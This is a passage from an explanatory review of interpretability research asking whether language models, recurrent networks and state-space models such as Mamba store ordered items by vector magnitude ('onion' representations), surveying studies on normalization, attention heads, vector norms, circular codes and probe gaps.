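Removing normalization also made the models overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy of the output, which measures how uncertain the predictions are, fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Baroni and colleagues fixed the model's three strongest confidence neurons at their average values. This raised the loss of the original model but had no effect on the model without normalization, which confirms that these neurons work by changing the normalization scale. Baroni and colleagues think that disabling these neurons explains only part of the overconfidence.

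Without layer normalization, the first token's vector in GPT-2 Medium was also much shorter. Its length stayed between about 300 and 500, whereas it normally reaches about 3,600, nearly ten times the length of other tokens' vectors.

After some retraining, GPT-2 can predict text nearly as well without using normalization to convey scale. This does not show how the original models used scale, because the retraining may have replaced one method with another. In the retrained models, a block receives different inputs for x and 2x, so peeling would no longer need a reference direction. But the penalty also pushed the vectors towards equal lengths, which left the models less freedom to store information in total length. The penalty did not restrict the relative sizes of features within a vector, and Baroni and colleagues did not test whether the models use those sizes to store sequences.

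## Why transformers have less need for scale-based storage, and where the need returns

Layer normalization makes peeling harder but does not rule it out, so a transformer could use an onion representation. Such a representation was useful to the recurrent networks in the repeat task because they had to hold a whole sequence in one vector before outputting any of it, which a transformer seldom has to do.

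### A separate vector for every token

When a transformer reads a token, each attention block computes and stores two vectors for it, a key and a value. For each later token, the block computes a query and takes its dot product with every stored key. It turns these dot products into positive weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted sum of the values. To repeat (a, b, c), the model only has to put nearly all the weight on the token that is due next, which it can find by its position or by the token before it. The model doesn't have to store all three tokens in one vector, so it doesn't need to use magnitude to encode their order.

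The drawback is that a transformer's memory grows with the text, whereas a recurrent network's state stays the same size. *Retrievit* (Pantazopoulos, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the growing memory helps. Models with about 150 million parameters were trained to find a given pair of tokens in a string of up to 100 and output the three tokens that follow it. Transformers learned this from far fewer examples than state-space models, a modern family of recurrent networks. Enlarging the fixed state helped, but even the model with the largest state did worse than a standard transformer. A transformer with no encoding of position learned as slowly as the state-space models, so keeping every token is not enough if the model can't easily tell where each one was.

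A transformer could still write an onion representation. Suppose one attention head gives a, b and c scores of 0, −0.92 and −1.83. The weights are then about 0.64, 0.26 and 0.10, each 0.4 times the one before, and the head outputs the sum of the three values scaled by those weights. But an attention block contains several heads, each with its own attention weights and output matrix. Three heads can each fetch one token and write it in a different direction, which keeps the result linearly readable. Storing items at different scales would help only if a single vector had to hold more items than the model had available directions.

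### Peeling with a fixed number of layers

Reading the ninth token of an onion representation takes eight successive subtractions. A recurrent network can do this because it peels one token per output step, using the same weights each time. A transformer has only as many steps in one pass as it has layers, 48 in GPT-2 XL, so a token deep in an onion would become readable late in the pass, with few layers left to use it. Each layer also has its own weights, so the transformer would have to learn the peeling step separately in every layer that used it. By contrast, a multilayer perceptron can check its input for thousands of linear directions at once, one per neuron.

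This limit is looser while a model is generating text. Suppose one vector holds a + 0.4b + 0.16c and the model has already output a and b, which now have their own vectors that attention can read. In principle, one attention head could read the stored sum while another read the vectors for a and b and added −(a + 0.4b), leaving 0.16c. Each output token would need only one subtraction, however long the sequence. The number of layers is therefore a reason to doubt deep peeling within one pass, but not peeling spread over the output tokens, which is how the recurrent networks do it.

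### Packing two numbers into one

The 2022 paper that gave the linear representation hypothesis its current form has an appendix on what nonlinear storage might look like. Its example packs two numbers x and y, each between 0 and 1, into one number:

t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y) / Z

Z is a whole number, and ⌊Zx⌋ is Zx rounded down. With Z = 10, x = 0.37 and y = 0.82, Zx is 3.7, which rounds down to 3, so t = (3 + 0.82)/10 = 0.382. To unpack t, a reader multiplies it by 10 and splits the result, 3.82, into 3 and 0.82. The 3 means x is between 0.3 and 0.4, and the 0.82 is exactly y.

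If x and y are random, the nonlinear code with Z = 3 narrows x to a third of its range. Guessing the middle of that third gives an average squared error of 1/108 in x, with no error in y. The best linear scheme, such as storing x alone or storing the average, leaves a total error of 1/12, nine times as much. A network can't round exactly, because rounding has jumps, but it can replace each jump with a steep slope. In the appendix's comparison, the nonlinear code still did better with slopes a tenth of a unit wide.

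The researchers nevertheless doubted that models use such codes widely. Most of a model's computation is linear, so it would have to unpack the numbers before it could do much with them. Packing would be worthwhile only if it saved space in the residual stream over many layers. They also expected training to have trouble finding the steep slopes and matching the packing to the unpacking. They counted about 12 neurons for each of the Z segments, so the code starts to beat linear compression only at 36 neurons in total. They added that this comparison puts superposition at a disadvantage because it uses one dimension and two numbers that are always active. They called their view that large models favour superposition "just intuition".

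The onion representations found two years later weaken some of these reasons. The narrow networks learned the code without difficulty, even with 16-bit numbers. The code needed no steep slopes because the stored items were tokens from a fixed list, so picking the highest-scoring token replaced rounding. It also didn't need separate neurons to unpack the stored items, because the output layer and the fed-back token did that.

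The argument about unpacking holds up best. In the repeat task, the network needs one token at a time, so it unpacks and uses each token in the same step. The networks trained without feedback did not have this advantage and mostly stored their tokens linearly. Predicting the next word of ordinary text can depend at the same time on the topic, the grammar and a name mentioned earlier, and a model that had packed these together would have to unpack them first. If a transformer packs anything, it is most likely information that it writes early, leaves alone for many layers and then uses in order.

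### Whether the architecture requires linear codes

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) makes the stronger claim that a transformer's design forces features into linear form. Two components that read the activation vector are purely linear, namely the output matrix and the path by which an attention head copies values from one token to another. The paper's theorem covers any feature that such a component decodes. If the component takes the dot product of a vector w with the activation vector, all texts with the same value of the feature must give the same dot product. Everything the component uses therefore lies in the same subspace for every text.

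The proof is sound, but its result depends mostly on the definition, which admits only features that a linear readout can recover. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the second token in an onion representation, which a linear readout can't recover. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that features which act through nonlinear gating, such as the matching of queries and keys, may behave differently. Multilayer perceptrons also read out features nonlinearly.

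The copying path creates no pressure against onion representations, because a linear map W turns a + 0.4b into Wa + 0.4Wb, which is the same code in new directions. Saurez and colleagues describe each feature as a fixed direction with a magnitude that varies from text to text, and an onion representation also fits that description.

Their main evidence comes from comparing the vector for a class word, such as "France", with vectors for sentences that only imply it, such as one about the country of the Eiffel Tower. In four tasks with LLaMA3-8B, between 86 and 98 per cent of attention heads placed the class word closer to sentences about its own class than to the others. With the class words' vectors as untrained probes, the best head sorted sentences into five countries with 83 per cent accuracy and into six emotions with 52 per cent. This supports the weak form of the hypothesis for such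 concepts, but none of the tasks required the model to store several items in order.

Another of their experiments bears more directly on storage and counts against the idea that transformers are linear throughout. They trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, but replaced its linear output layer with a small nonlinear network. The model reached about 95 per cent accuracy, while a linear probe on the same vectors reached about 20 per cent. With other random starting points, the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded too. Saurez and colleagues take this as evidence that codes become linear because the layers that read them are linear. But in the middle of an ordinary transformer, perceptrons do much of the reading, so the situation there is closer to that of the nonlinear output network.

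### What training favours

Another explanation starts from the training objective. As Lee and colleagues describe it, an analysis by Jiang and colleagues (2024) shows that the softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, and the usual loss for next-word prediction promote linear structure. The form of the output makes this plausible. If emb(x) is the final vector for a text x and unemb(y) is the output vector for a word y, then

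log [P(king | x) / P(queen | x)] = emb(x) · (unemb(king) − unemb(queen))

The model's choice between "king" and "queen" must therefore depend on one dot product with the final vector. Lee and colleagues stress that the formula describes only the last layer, so the result doesn't establish anything about earlier layers. Yet linear probes and edits for sentiment work best in the middle layers and get worse towards the end, so the evidence for linear codes is strongest in layers the theory doesn't cover. Even at the last layer, an onion representation would satisfy the objective as long as the token stored at the largest scale was the one to output next.

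The training text also matters. Lee and colleagues cite Merullo and colleagues (2025), who studied GPT-J and OLMo 7B and found linear directions for relations whose words often appear together, such as country and capital, but not for rarer pairings, such as company and chief executive. The models may store the rarer relations nonlinearly, or they may have learned too little about most chief executives to represent the relation at all.

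Taken together, these arguments explain why linear codes are common in transformers. They don't show that a transformer must use them for everything.

### State-space layers and their fixed memory

State-space models bring back the memory that made onion representations useful, and Csordás and colleagues believe, without having tested it, that such codes can arise there too. The best known is Mamba, whose state changes with each token as follows (for a single entry):

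h_t = e^(Δ_t A) h_{t−1} + Δ_t B_t x_t

A is negative, so the first factor lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks the old state. The gate Δ_t controls both terms. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) explains that a high value nearly resets the state in favour of the new token, while a low value preserves the state and adds little of the new token. The readout is the dot product of the state with a vector C_t. *Sequential Token Merging* (2025) writes the state as a sum over all past inputs, each multiplied by every decay factor that came after it. Token sizes in the gated recurrent unit follow the same pattern.

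This rule can easily produce an onion. If A = −1 and the gate stays at 0.92, each step keeps 40 per cent of the old state. Three successive tokens then have relative sizes of 0.16, 0.4 and 1. The newest is the largest, so peeling would return the tokens in reverse order. For the oldest to be the largest, the gate has to close as the sequence goes on, as it does in the gated recurrent unit.

That is harder for Mamba, though, because it computes the gate from the current input alone. In the first block, that input contains only the current token and, through a short convolution, a few tokens before it, so the gate can't distinguish the third position from the eighth. Later blocks could receive a position signal from earlier ones. The newer Mamba-2 suits an onion in one respect, because within a single state a token's contribution shrinks without changing direction. According to *LaTIM* (2025),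 Mamba-2 multiplies the state by a single number at each step, whereas Mamba uses a separate factor for each entry.

### Recall by key

A state-space model also has a way to store items that involves no stacking. Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, worked out how Mamba looks up facts it has just read. After "A 6 B 3 C 7", the model sees "B" and has to answer 3. The convolution joins each token to the one before it, so that the model can store the pair. Its state is a table of numbers, to which each pair adds the product of a value vector v and a key vector k:

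H = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + v₃k₃ᵀ

Multiplying H by the key k₂ gives v₂ plus v₁ and v₃, each scaled by its key's overlap with k₂. If the overlaps are near zero, the result is close to v₂. The model reads any pair in one linear step without removing the others first.

Koren and colleagues found this mechanism by removing parts of trained models until only the essential circuit remained. When they translated the state back into tokens, it matched the table of pairs in the text. The number of entries in the state must grow roughly in proportion to the number of facts times the logarithm of the vocabulary size. For 16 facts and a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens, that is about 110 entries, ignoring constants. A guarantee for every possible input would take roughly the square of this, or about 12,000 entries. Linear reading in general has a similar gap between typical and worst cases.

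Without decay, the simplified layer is a form of linear attention, which replaces the growing memory of ordinary attention with a fixed-size table. Gated linear attention adds a decay factor, so it can distinguish items in the same two ways, by key or by size.

Recall by key can also reproduce a sequence if each token serves as the key for the next. This fails when a token repeats, as in (a, b, a, c), where the key a leads to both b and c. If the state halves at every step, the table holds 0.25b + c under that key, and the model recalls c. The sizes of the stored items would then reflect their order, even though the model mainly stores items by key. In one test by Pantazopoulos and colleagues, the model saw a pair of tokens and then a string in which that pair occurred several times with different continuations. Mamba-2 chose the continuation from the last part of the string more than 80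 per cent of the time. Fading would produce this preference, but so would overwriting the earlier answer, and only editing the state could distinguish the two explanations.

### The spiral of neighbouring positions

Pantazopoulos and colleagues also found that state-space models arrange positions in a spiral. The task was to read 200 tokens and a query token, then output a label for the query's position, such as "37". Transformers with position information learned the task from about 7 million examples, and hybrids needed about 12 million. Pure state-space models had not reached 95 per cent accuracy after 20 million. In the state-space models, the embeddings of the 200 labels formed a smooth spiral when projected onto two dimensions, with neighbouring positions side by side. The hybrids' embeddings moved away from the spiral during training but kept neighbours together. The transformers'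 embeddings showed no such order, with or without position information.

This resembles the spiral that Momeni and colleagues proposed for English words, but this one is in the embeddings of the labels the model outputs, so it doesn't show how the state holds the 200 tokens. Pantazopoulos and colleagues attribute Mamba's spiral to its step-by-step updates and suspect that it slows learning, since the task requires the model to tell neighbours apart.

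State-space models first answered correctly for tokens at the beginning and end of the string and only later for those in the middle, which gives slightly more evidence about the state. With a single onion, recall would be better at one end, because sizes either rise or fall along the sequence. Good recall at both ends suggests that different parts of the state store different stretches of the string, though two onions side by side, one favouring early tokens and the other late ones, would produce the same pattern.

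### Mamba as a language model

There is even less evidence from Mamba models trained on ordinary text. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) cites a proof that a token's influence on the state decays exponentially with the length of the input, and measures what the model forgets by reconstructing text from its state. An onion that stores the newest token at the largest scale requires exponential decay, but ordinary forgetting would look the same. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that the norm of the state grows as a text repeats itself, but this is the size of the whole state, not of the separate items in it.

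A fixed-size state may limit a language model less than one would expect. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare Mamba with the transformer Pythia. In one matched pair of features, Mamba's combined web addresses, timestamps and hyphens, while Pythia kept such items separate. The suggested explanation is that Mamba uses less capacity for formatting, which leaves more for meaning, but this is a single case. The state is also hard to probe. *Lost in State Space* (2026) tried to extract sentence summaries from a frozen Mamba with 130 million parameters, and representations taken from the raw state collapsed when the text was not divided into patches.

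No published experiment appears to have tested a Mamba-type model for an onion representation. The closest experiment is in *LaTIM*, where small Mamba models learned to repeat 50 tokens. *LaTIM* measures how strongly each token affects the others, which would not reveal whether the state marks position by magnitude.

Hybrid language models have less need for scale-based storage than pure state-space models do. Hybrids such as Nemotron-H alternate state-space blocks with attention blocks or run the two side by side. In the pair-finding task of Pantazopoulos and colleagues, adding one attention block after every four Mamba blocks greatly improved performance. Hybrids with more attention learned faster than pure transformers and handled strings several times longer than any in training. Attention can fetch the exact tokens, so the fixed state doesn't have to store them exactly. If state-space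 layers use onion representations, pure state-space models are a better place to look for them than hybrids.

### Whole passages in one vector

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025), researchers froze a language model and adjusted one input vector until the model could reproduce a chosen text from that vector alone. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, made the test stricter by lengthening the text one token at a time and requiring perfect output. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced 1,438 tokens on average, and the much smaller Pythia-1.4B reproduced 430.

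This setting has everything that favoured onions in the recurrent networks: one vector, a fixed order, and outputs that return as inputs. But a simple onion can't hold this many tokens. If each token were stored at 0.4 times the size of the one before, the last of 1,438 tokens would have a size of about 10⁻⁵⁷², and the smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number is about 10⁻⁴⁵. The vector also carries less information than the token count suggests, because the model can predict much of the text without it. Tarasov and colleagues estimate that the vector contributes about 4,400 bits, or three bits per token and roughly one bit for each of its 4,096 entries.

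Other findings also fit an onion badly. When cramming left about 1 per cent of tokens wrong, almost all the errors were in the first two tokens, which would be the largest and safest in an onion with the first token on top. (The model can use the preceding text to predict later tokens, which may explain part of this.) Tarasov and colleagues found that equally good vectors for the same text could be nearly at right angles, whereas an onion would give each text more or less one vector. *CoRoVA* (2025), a study of code completion, reports that a slight change to a crammed vector often produced completely different text. A slight change to an onion should damage the smallest tokens first.

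Tarasov and colleagues conclude that the vector steers the model more than it stores the text. It receives 20 to 60 per cent of the attention in the middle layers, and placing it before a prompt almost destroys the model's ability to generate useful answers, even when the original text is still in the context. Blocking the vector's effects in the early layers restores that ability. Capacity also rose with the number of layers they kept, so decoding the vector does seem to require depth. However, an optimizer searched for each vector separately, and no model learned to write them. The results therefore show what a transformer can decode from an optimized vector, but not how it would store a passage itself.

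### Reasoning in continuous vectors

A model that reasons in continuous vectors feeds its final activation vector back as the next input instead of choosing a word at each step, so it can pass on more than one word's worth of information. If a single vector had to carry several intermediate results in order, the model could store each one at a different scale.

Scale-based storage is less likely in a transformer that reasons with returned vectors than in the repeat task, for two reasons. First, the transformer keeps the keys and values of every reasoning step, so it can spread its results over several steps and look each one up later. Second, the returned token in the repeat task identifies exactly what to subtract, whereas a returned vector still contains the whole mixture, so the model has to find the largest item itself before removing it. Training the model to output a word after every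 few vectors would supply some of this missing information. A network with a narrow vector and few steps would then operate under conditions much closer to those of the small recurrent networks.

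## What tests for magnitude coding in pretrained language models have found

Transformers seldom need to store several items at different magnitudes, but few studies have measured whether trained models do so. Lee and colleagues compiled a table of 18 published results about linear and nonlinear representations. Twelve describe linear representations, five describe nonlinear ones, and in one case the researchers found no representation. The only onion representation in the table is the one Csordás and colleagues found in a small recurrent network.

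This tally reflects what researchers have looked for and published, so it is not evidence that language models lack onion representations. In another table, Lee and colleagues list nearly 40 papers that use the linear representation hypothesis to justify linear tools, which would mostly miss an onion representation, and six that report counterexamples to the hypothesis. No published study appears to have tried the onion edit or the peeling probe on a pretrained transformer. Several studies have measured what correlates with the size of an activation vector, or of one part of it.

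### Attention heads that write position

The most direct test concerns position. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, predicted what each of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 Small would write on average, given the tokens in the text but not their order. Of the 20 heads that departed furthest from the prediction, five mainly write information about position. These are heads 2, 3, 8 and 10 in layer 1 and head 7 in layer 2, counting from 0.

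GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to every token before the first layer, so these heads can use position information. After Adler and colleagues subtracted each head's average output for the current token, position explained 90 to 99 per cent of the remaining variation.

Three of the heads attend mainly to the marker that opens the text. Each one in effect multiplies a fixed vector by the amount of attention it gives the marker, which changes smoothly with the position of the current token, so one might expect a magnitude code here. The amount of attention followed position closely, with rank correlations between 0.85 and 0.94 in absolute value, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the correlation between position and the length of the positional output was at most 0.31.

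The length of the positional output is a poor guide to position in the text. Along its main direction, the output starts on one side of zero, crosses zero around the middle of the text and ends on the other side, so it is long at both ends and short in the middle. Along a second direction, it traces an arc. Together the two coordinates form a smooth curve and account for 97 to 98 per cent of the positional output.

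Adler and colleagues conclude that the heads encode position by coordinates rather than magnitude. The weak correlation alone would not establish this, because the change of sign depends partly on subtracting the average. Suppose a head outputs 0.2v at the start of a text, 0.5v in the middle and 0.8v at the end, where v is a fixed vector. The output gets steadily longer, but subtracting the average, 0.5v, leaves −0.3v, 0 and 0.3v, so the first and last outputs have the same length.

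A better reason to reject an onion representation is that the heads write position in the same few directions for every token. In an onion representation, the directions that carry the word would also carry its position. Position here is therefore an ordinary linear feature with a number as its value. A linear readout of the heads' output recovered about two thirds of the variation in position.

To check whether GPT-2 uses this code, Adler and colleagues found the 20 dimensions that hold most of it and removed them from the five heads' outputs. This raised the loss by 0.0117. Removing the same dimensions from other heads in layer 1 raised it by only 0.0003, and removing 20 random dimensions raised it by 0.0011. The loss rose most when the model had to predict part of a number. GPT-2's original position vectors stayed in place, so later layers must rely on the second copy that these heads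 write. The experiment doesn't test the format of the code, though, because removing dimensions removes both direction and size.

Adler and colleagues found no such group of heads in Gemma-2-2B. That model uses rotary position encoding, in which position affects how well a query matches a key but does not enter the values that a head copies. Many newer models also use rotary encoding, so we can infer little about how they handle position from a result about five heads in GPT-2 Small.

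### What the length of a vector goes along with

Other studies have measured the length of the whole activation vector. Aparin and Gaintseva's probes recovered almost no information about truthfulness, sentiment or toxicity from it. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe for the sentiment of short film-review excerpts was right 92.5 per cent of the time on full vectors, 92.4 per cent on vectors rescaled to length one, and 53.4 per cent on length alone. Length-only probes stayed near chance even in Gemma-2-9B, where length varied widely. Three quarters of the way through that model, the length of the vector for a prompt's last token had a standard deviation of 53 per cent of its mean, compared with 6 to 9 per cent in the Llama and Qwen models.

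Length does correlate with some simpler properties, such as being first in the text. The first token's vector is unusually long in both GPT-2 and LLaMA, and *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) reports that in LLaMA this happens to almost any token placed first, not just the usual opening marker. Length therefore depends on position, but only in separating the first token from the rest. Aparin and Gaintseva found that the vectors of generated tokens had nearly the same length at every position in most instruction-tuned models. The first token's extra length also tends to come from a few fixed entries of the vector, so a linear probe could detect it.

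*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites earlier findings that frequent tokens have shorter embeddings than rare ones. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) reports a rank correlation of −0.63 between a token's count in a large collection of web text and the variance of its embedding's entries, which is closely related to length. Layer normalization makes these lengths equal before the embeddings reach the first attention block. But a token's frequency could still be extracted after normalization, so the vector's direction must also encode it.

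Models also seem to use token frequency through a direction in their output scores. Stolfo and colleagues looked for neurons that act through this direction, in addition to those that regulate confidence through normalization. A less certain model tends to make predictions closer to plain token frequencies, and these neurons help adjust how close.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) make the most ambitious claim about length in *The Tell-Tale Norm*, which links it to reasoning. They used sparse autoencoders to find directions that are more active when a model writes out its reasoning than when it answers at once. In three Qwen3 models and LLaMA3-8B, the activity of these directions had a rank correlation of 0.84 to 0.88 with the length of the vector. Length in the last quarter of the layers also had a correlation of 0.52 to 0.67 with the uncertainty of the final prediction.

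The first of these correlations is partly due to depth. It pools all layers, and both quantities rise sharply in the last quarter of the layers, so they would correlate even if they were unrelated within each layer.

Zhang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the link. If h is the activation vector and z_i is the value of feature i, and the features' directions are nearly at right angles, then

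‖h‖² ≈ Σ z_i²

In a linear code, a vector gets longer when more features are active or the same features are more active. For example, if features have perpendicular directions, two with values of 3 and 4 give a vector of length 5, and adding a third with a value of 12 raises the length to 13. If reasoning adds features, the vector should therefore get longer during reasoning, even if no later layer reads its length.

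Zhang and colleagues shrank unusually long vectors in the last quarter of Qwen3-14B's layers to a tenth of their length. This lowered scores on reasoning tests much more than shrinking the vectors of an equal share of randomly chosen tokens. They take this as evidence that length has a function in reasoning, but the result mainly shows that the tokens with long vectors are important. After the shrinking, whatever the next block adds is ten times as large relative to the remaining vector. This would disrupt the information at an important token, whatever format it was stored in. The experiment also moved the longest vectors furthest, whereas Vardhan and Teja matched their disturbances for distance.

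Vector length can still be useful when running these models. Zhang and colleagues used it to decide where a model should repeat a layer, when to strengthen its current state and which of several answers to keep. Scores rose by an average of 4.5 per cent of their starting values. However, the method for choosing among answers adds up vector lengths over every token, so it tends to favour longer answers as well as longer vectors.

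### Tokens that behave like magnets

Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026), in *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, looked for patterns that appear only when length and direction are considered together. They calculated the cosine between one token's vector and the vector of every token in the same passage. The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. If these cosines predict the lengths of the vectors, the chosen token is a "magnet". An attracting magnet has higher cosines with longer vectors, and a repelling magnet has higher cosines with shorter ones. A magnet's strength is the share of the variation in length that a straight-line fit on the cosines explains.

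Liu and colleagues tested BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5-3B, Gemma3-1B and Llama3.2-3B on 100 paragraphs of about 200 words. In all but BERT, a token's vector can't depend on later tokens, so they gave these models each paragraph twice and measured the second copy. Magnets with a strength of 0.7 to 0.8 were common in every model. In the early layers, the repelling magnets were mostly function words, such as "the" and "of", and the correlation between magnet strength and type of word reached 0.8. In later layers, the balance between attracting and repelling magnets shifted differently in each model.

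Ordinary sums of vectors can produce the same pattern as magnets, although Liu and colleagues see no clear reason why a transformer would develop magnets and take their regularity as a sign of deliberate organization. Suppose every vector is the sum of a shared unit vector r and a token-specific part perpendicular to r.

| Size of the token's own part | Length of the vector | Cosine with r |
|---|---|---|
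| 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 0.45 |

The shortest vectors are closest to r, so any token that lies almost along r will be a repelling magnet. If the token's own part stays at 1 and the shared part varies instead, the longest vectors are closest to r, and such a token will be an attracting magnet.

Word frequency could explain the magnets in the early layers. Function words are among the most frequent words, and frequent tokens have short embeddings. If function words also point in similar directions, each lies close to other short vectors and would therefore count as a repelling magnet. Liu and colleagues say they have no concrete explanation.

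The study tested whether magnets matter in versions of BERT trained to label parts of speech and to classify sentiment. It removed strong repelling magnets by replacing their vectors in an early layer with zeros, and compared this with removing the same number of random tokens. The table gives the accuracy after each removal, in per cent. Without any removal, both models were more than 90 per cent accurate.

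| Layer | Parts of speech, magnets removed | Parts of speech, random tokens removed | Sentiment, magnets removed | Sentiment, random tokens removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 74 | 61 | 78 |
| 2 | 11 | 79 | 81 | 84 |
| 3 | 43 | 86 | 82 | 90 |

Removing attracting magnets in the last three layers lowered sentiment accuracy to between 70 and 85 per cent and barely affected part-of-speech accuracy.

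These differences are large, but replacing a vector with zeros removes all the information stored for that token, in its direction as well as its length. A model that has lost most of its function words will probably label parts of speech badly whether or not the lengths of their vectors carried information. Liu and colleagues recognize this problem in another task. In a version of BERT trained to find the answer to a question in a passage, the words of the answer became the strongest repelling magnets in the final layer. They chose not to remove these words, because the model can't find an answer that is no longer there, and the failure would not be evidence about magnets. The same objection applies to the removals they did carry out. A better test would change the lengths of the vectors and keep their directions, or compare function words that are strong magnets with function words that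 are not.

On this evidence, magnets are a statistical pattern, and it remains open whether any model uses them as a code. Even if a model does, that would not show that it uses an onion representation. Magnets concern the lengths of different tokens' vectors, while an onion representation depends on the relative sizes of several items inside one vector, which Liu and colleagues did not measure.

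### Circles and helices

Researchers have found several nonlinear structures in pretrained language models, and the best evidence is for circles. Engels and colleagues found the circles by grouping similar directions that sparse autoencoders had learned. Weekdays and months form circles in GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B, and the years of the twentieth century form one in GPT-2 Small.

Engels and colleagues tested whether models compute with the circles that represent days and months, using prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 questions about days correctly and 125 of 144 about months, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10, although it has the circles too, so having them doesn't mean that a model can calculate with them. In Mistral and Llama, the researchers also moved the point on the circle to a different day or month and set the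 rest of the vector to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector.

Engels and colleagues also tested size directly by placing the point for the day at 100 angles and at distances of 0 to 2 from the centre (the true circle has a radius of 1). Mistral's answer depended on the angle. If this plane held an onion representation, shrinking "Monday" to 0.4 of its size should have turned it into a Monday in a later place, but it was still simply Monday. In the circles from the autoencoders, distance from the centre reflected the feature's "intensity", as size does in a linear representation. However, the prompts contained only one starting day, so the model had no sequence of days to keep in order.

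Lee and colleagues cite Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), who found that GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and LLaMA3 8B represent numbers as spirals when adding two-digit numbers. They also list a spiral for the periodic table in LLaMA3 70B. Such a spiral, or helix, combines a circle with a straight line. If one turn covers ten numbers, 3, 13 and 23 have the same position on the circle but different heights. The position gives the last digit, and the height gives the number's rough size. This fits earlier work, cited by Engels and colleagues, that found linear features for numbers with the same last digit.

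The helix's height grows with the number, so a larger number may have a longer vector. But the helix is not an onion representation, because height has its own direction, and a linear probe can read it like any other feature whose value is a number.

Lee and colleagues also classify "centroid affinity" representations, which relate features to reference vectors called centroids, as nonlinear. Walker and colleagues (2025) reported this kind of representation for handwritten digits in DINOv2, an image model, and for the token "an" in GPT-2 Large. Their evidence from language is therefore limited to one token in one model. Neither feature involves an ordered sequence of items, so neither needs a code that marks order by magnitude.

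### Counting characters in a line

The most detailed study of a curved code is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text of a fixed width. Because the model receives tokens rather than characters, it has to compute how many characters the current line contains, compare this with the width of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word will fit. The researchers gave it prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

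Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activation vectors for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages form a twisting curve, with six dimensions capturing 95 per cent of the variation among them. The model therefore doesn't store the count along one direction, although a linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 accounted for 98.5 per cent of the variation in the count, which would usually suggest that it does. The code is not exact, since probes trained to predict the count were typically off by about five characters.

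Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as a compromise. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions, while a single direction would leave neighbouring counts too hard to tell apart. A curve through six dimensions keeps different counts reasonably distinct. So the large model saves space here by placing counts along a curve, not by storing items at different magnitudes.

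The model uses the curve to make predictions. When the researchers removed the curve's dimensions from an early layer, the loss rose substantially only where the next token should have been a line break. They also took a prompt whose last line had 42 characters and replaced its position on the curve with the average position for other character counts. Making this replacement in six dimensions of three early layers was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

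The model must also combine several quantities, which it separates by direction. Attention heads estimate how close the end of the line is by rotating the curve for the current count so that it lines up with the curve for the line width at a certain offset. The model then stores the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so that it can use a linear cutoff to determine whether the word fits. In an onion representation, the two quantities would share their directions and differ in size. Gurnee and colleagues instead treat the size of the vector in the six-dimensional subspace as a measure of the model's confidence in its count.

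A curve suits character counts because neighbouring counts nearly always require the same decision, so confusing 41 with 42 seldom matters. The tokens in the repeat task have no natural order, and confusing two of them is always a mistake. The line-break experiments did not test how a language model would store a list of such tokens in a single vector.

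## What nonlinear probes show, and what a conclusive search would need

Researchers who suspect nonlinear storage usually train a linear and a nonlinear probe on the same activation vectors and compare their accuracy. If the nonlinear probe does better, the vectors contain information that the linear probe missed. Researchers have found this difference, called the probe gap, in several pretrained language models. Yet according to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), no one had shown that a pretrained large language model stores a variable nonlinearly and also uses it. A probe gap is not enough to show this, because a nonlinear probe can outperform a linear one by computing the variable from other information that is stored linearly. An onion representation, although nonlinear, may produce almost no gap.

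### What a probe can work out for itself

Suppose a vector stores two yes-or-no features, x and y, in separate directions. A linear probe can read either one, but it can't compute whether exactly one of them is true. A small neural network can, using x + y − 2 · ReLU(x + y − 1), which is 1 when exactly one feature is true and 0 when both or neither are. The nonlinear probe would be more accurate than the linear one, even though the model stored both features linearly and may never have combined them.

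*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2026) shows how far this problem extends. It proves that two different prompts almost never give a transformer the same activation vector at the last token. For any two prompts, the squared distance between these vectors is a smooth function of the model's weights, of a type that is zero either for all weights or only on a vanishingly thin set of them. A single choice of weights that gives the prompts different vectors rules out the first case. Random starting weights then fall outside the thin set with probability one, and gradient descent does not move them into it. The researchers also compared about five billion pairs of prompts and found no pair with the same vector. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair were 0.62 apart.

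The last vector therefore determines the whole prompt, so in principle some probe could read any property of the prompt from that vector, even whether the number of letters is prime. That doesn't mean the model has computed the property or will use it.

Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm recovered 20-token prompts exactly from GPT-2 Small, but it needs the vectors at every position. They leave recovery from the last vector alone to later work. They also point out that the information is present even when a probe fails. We therefore learn little when a powerful nonlinear probe succeeds.

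### Control tasks

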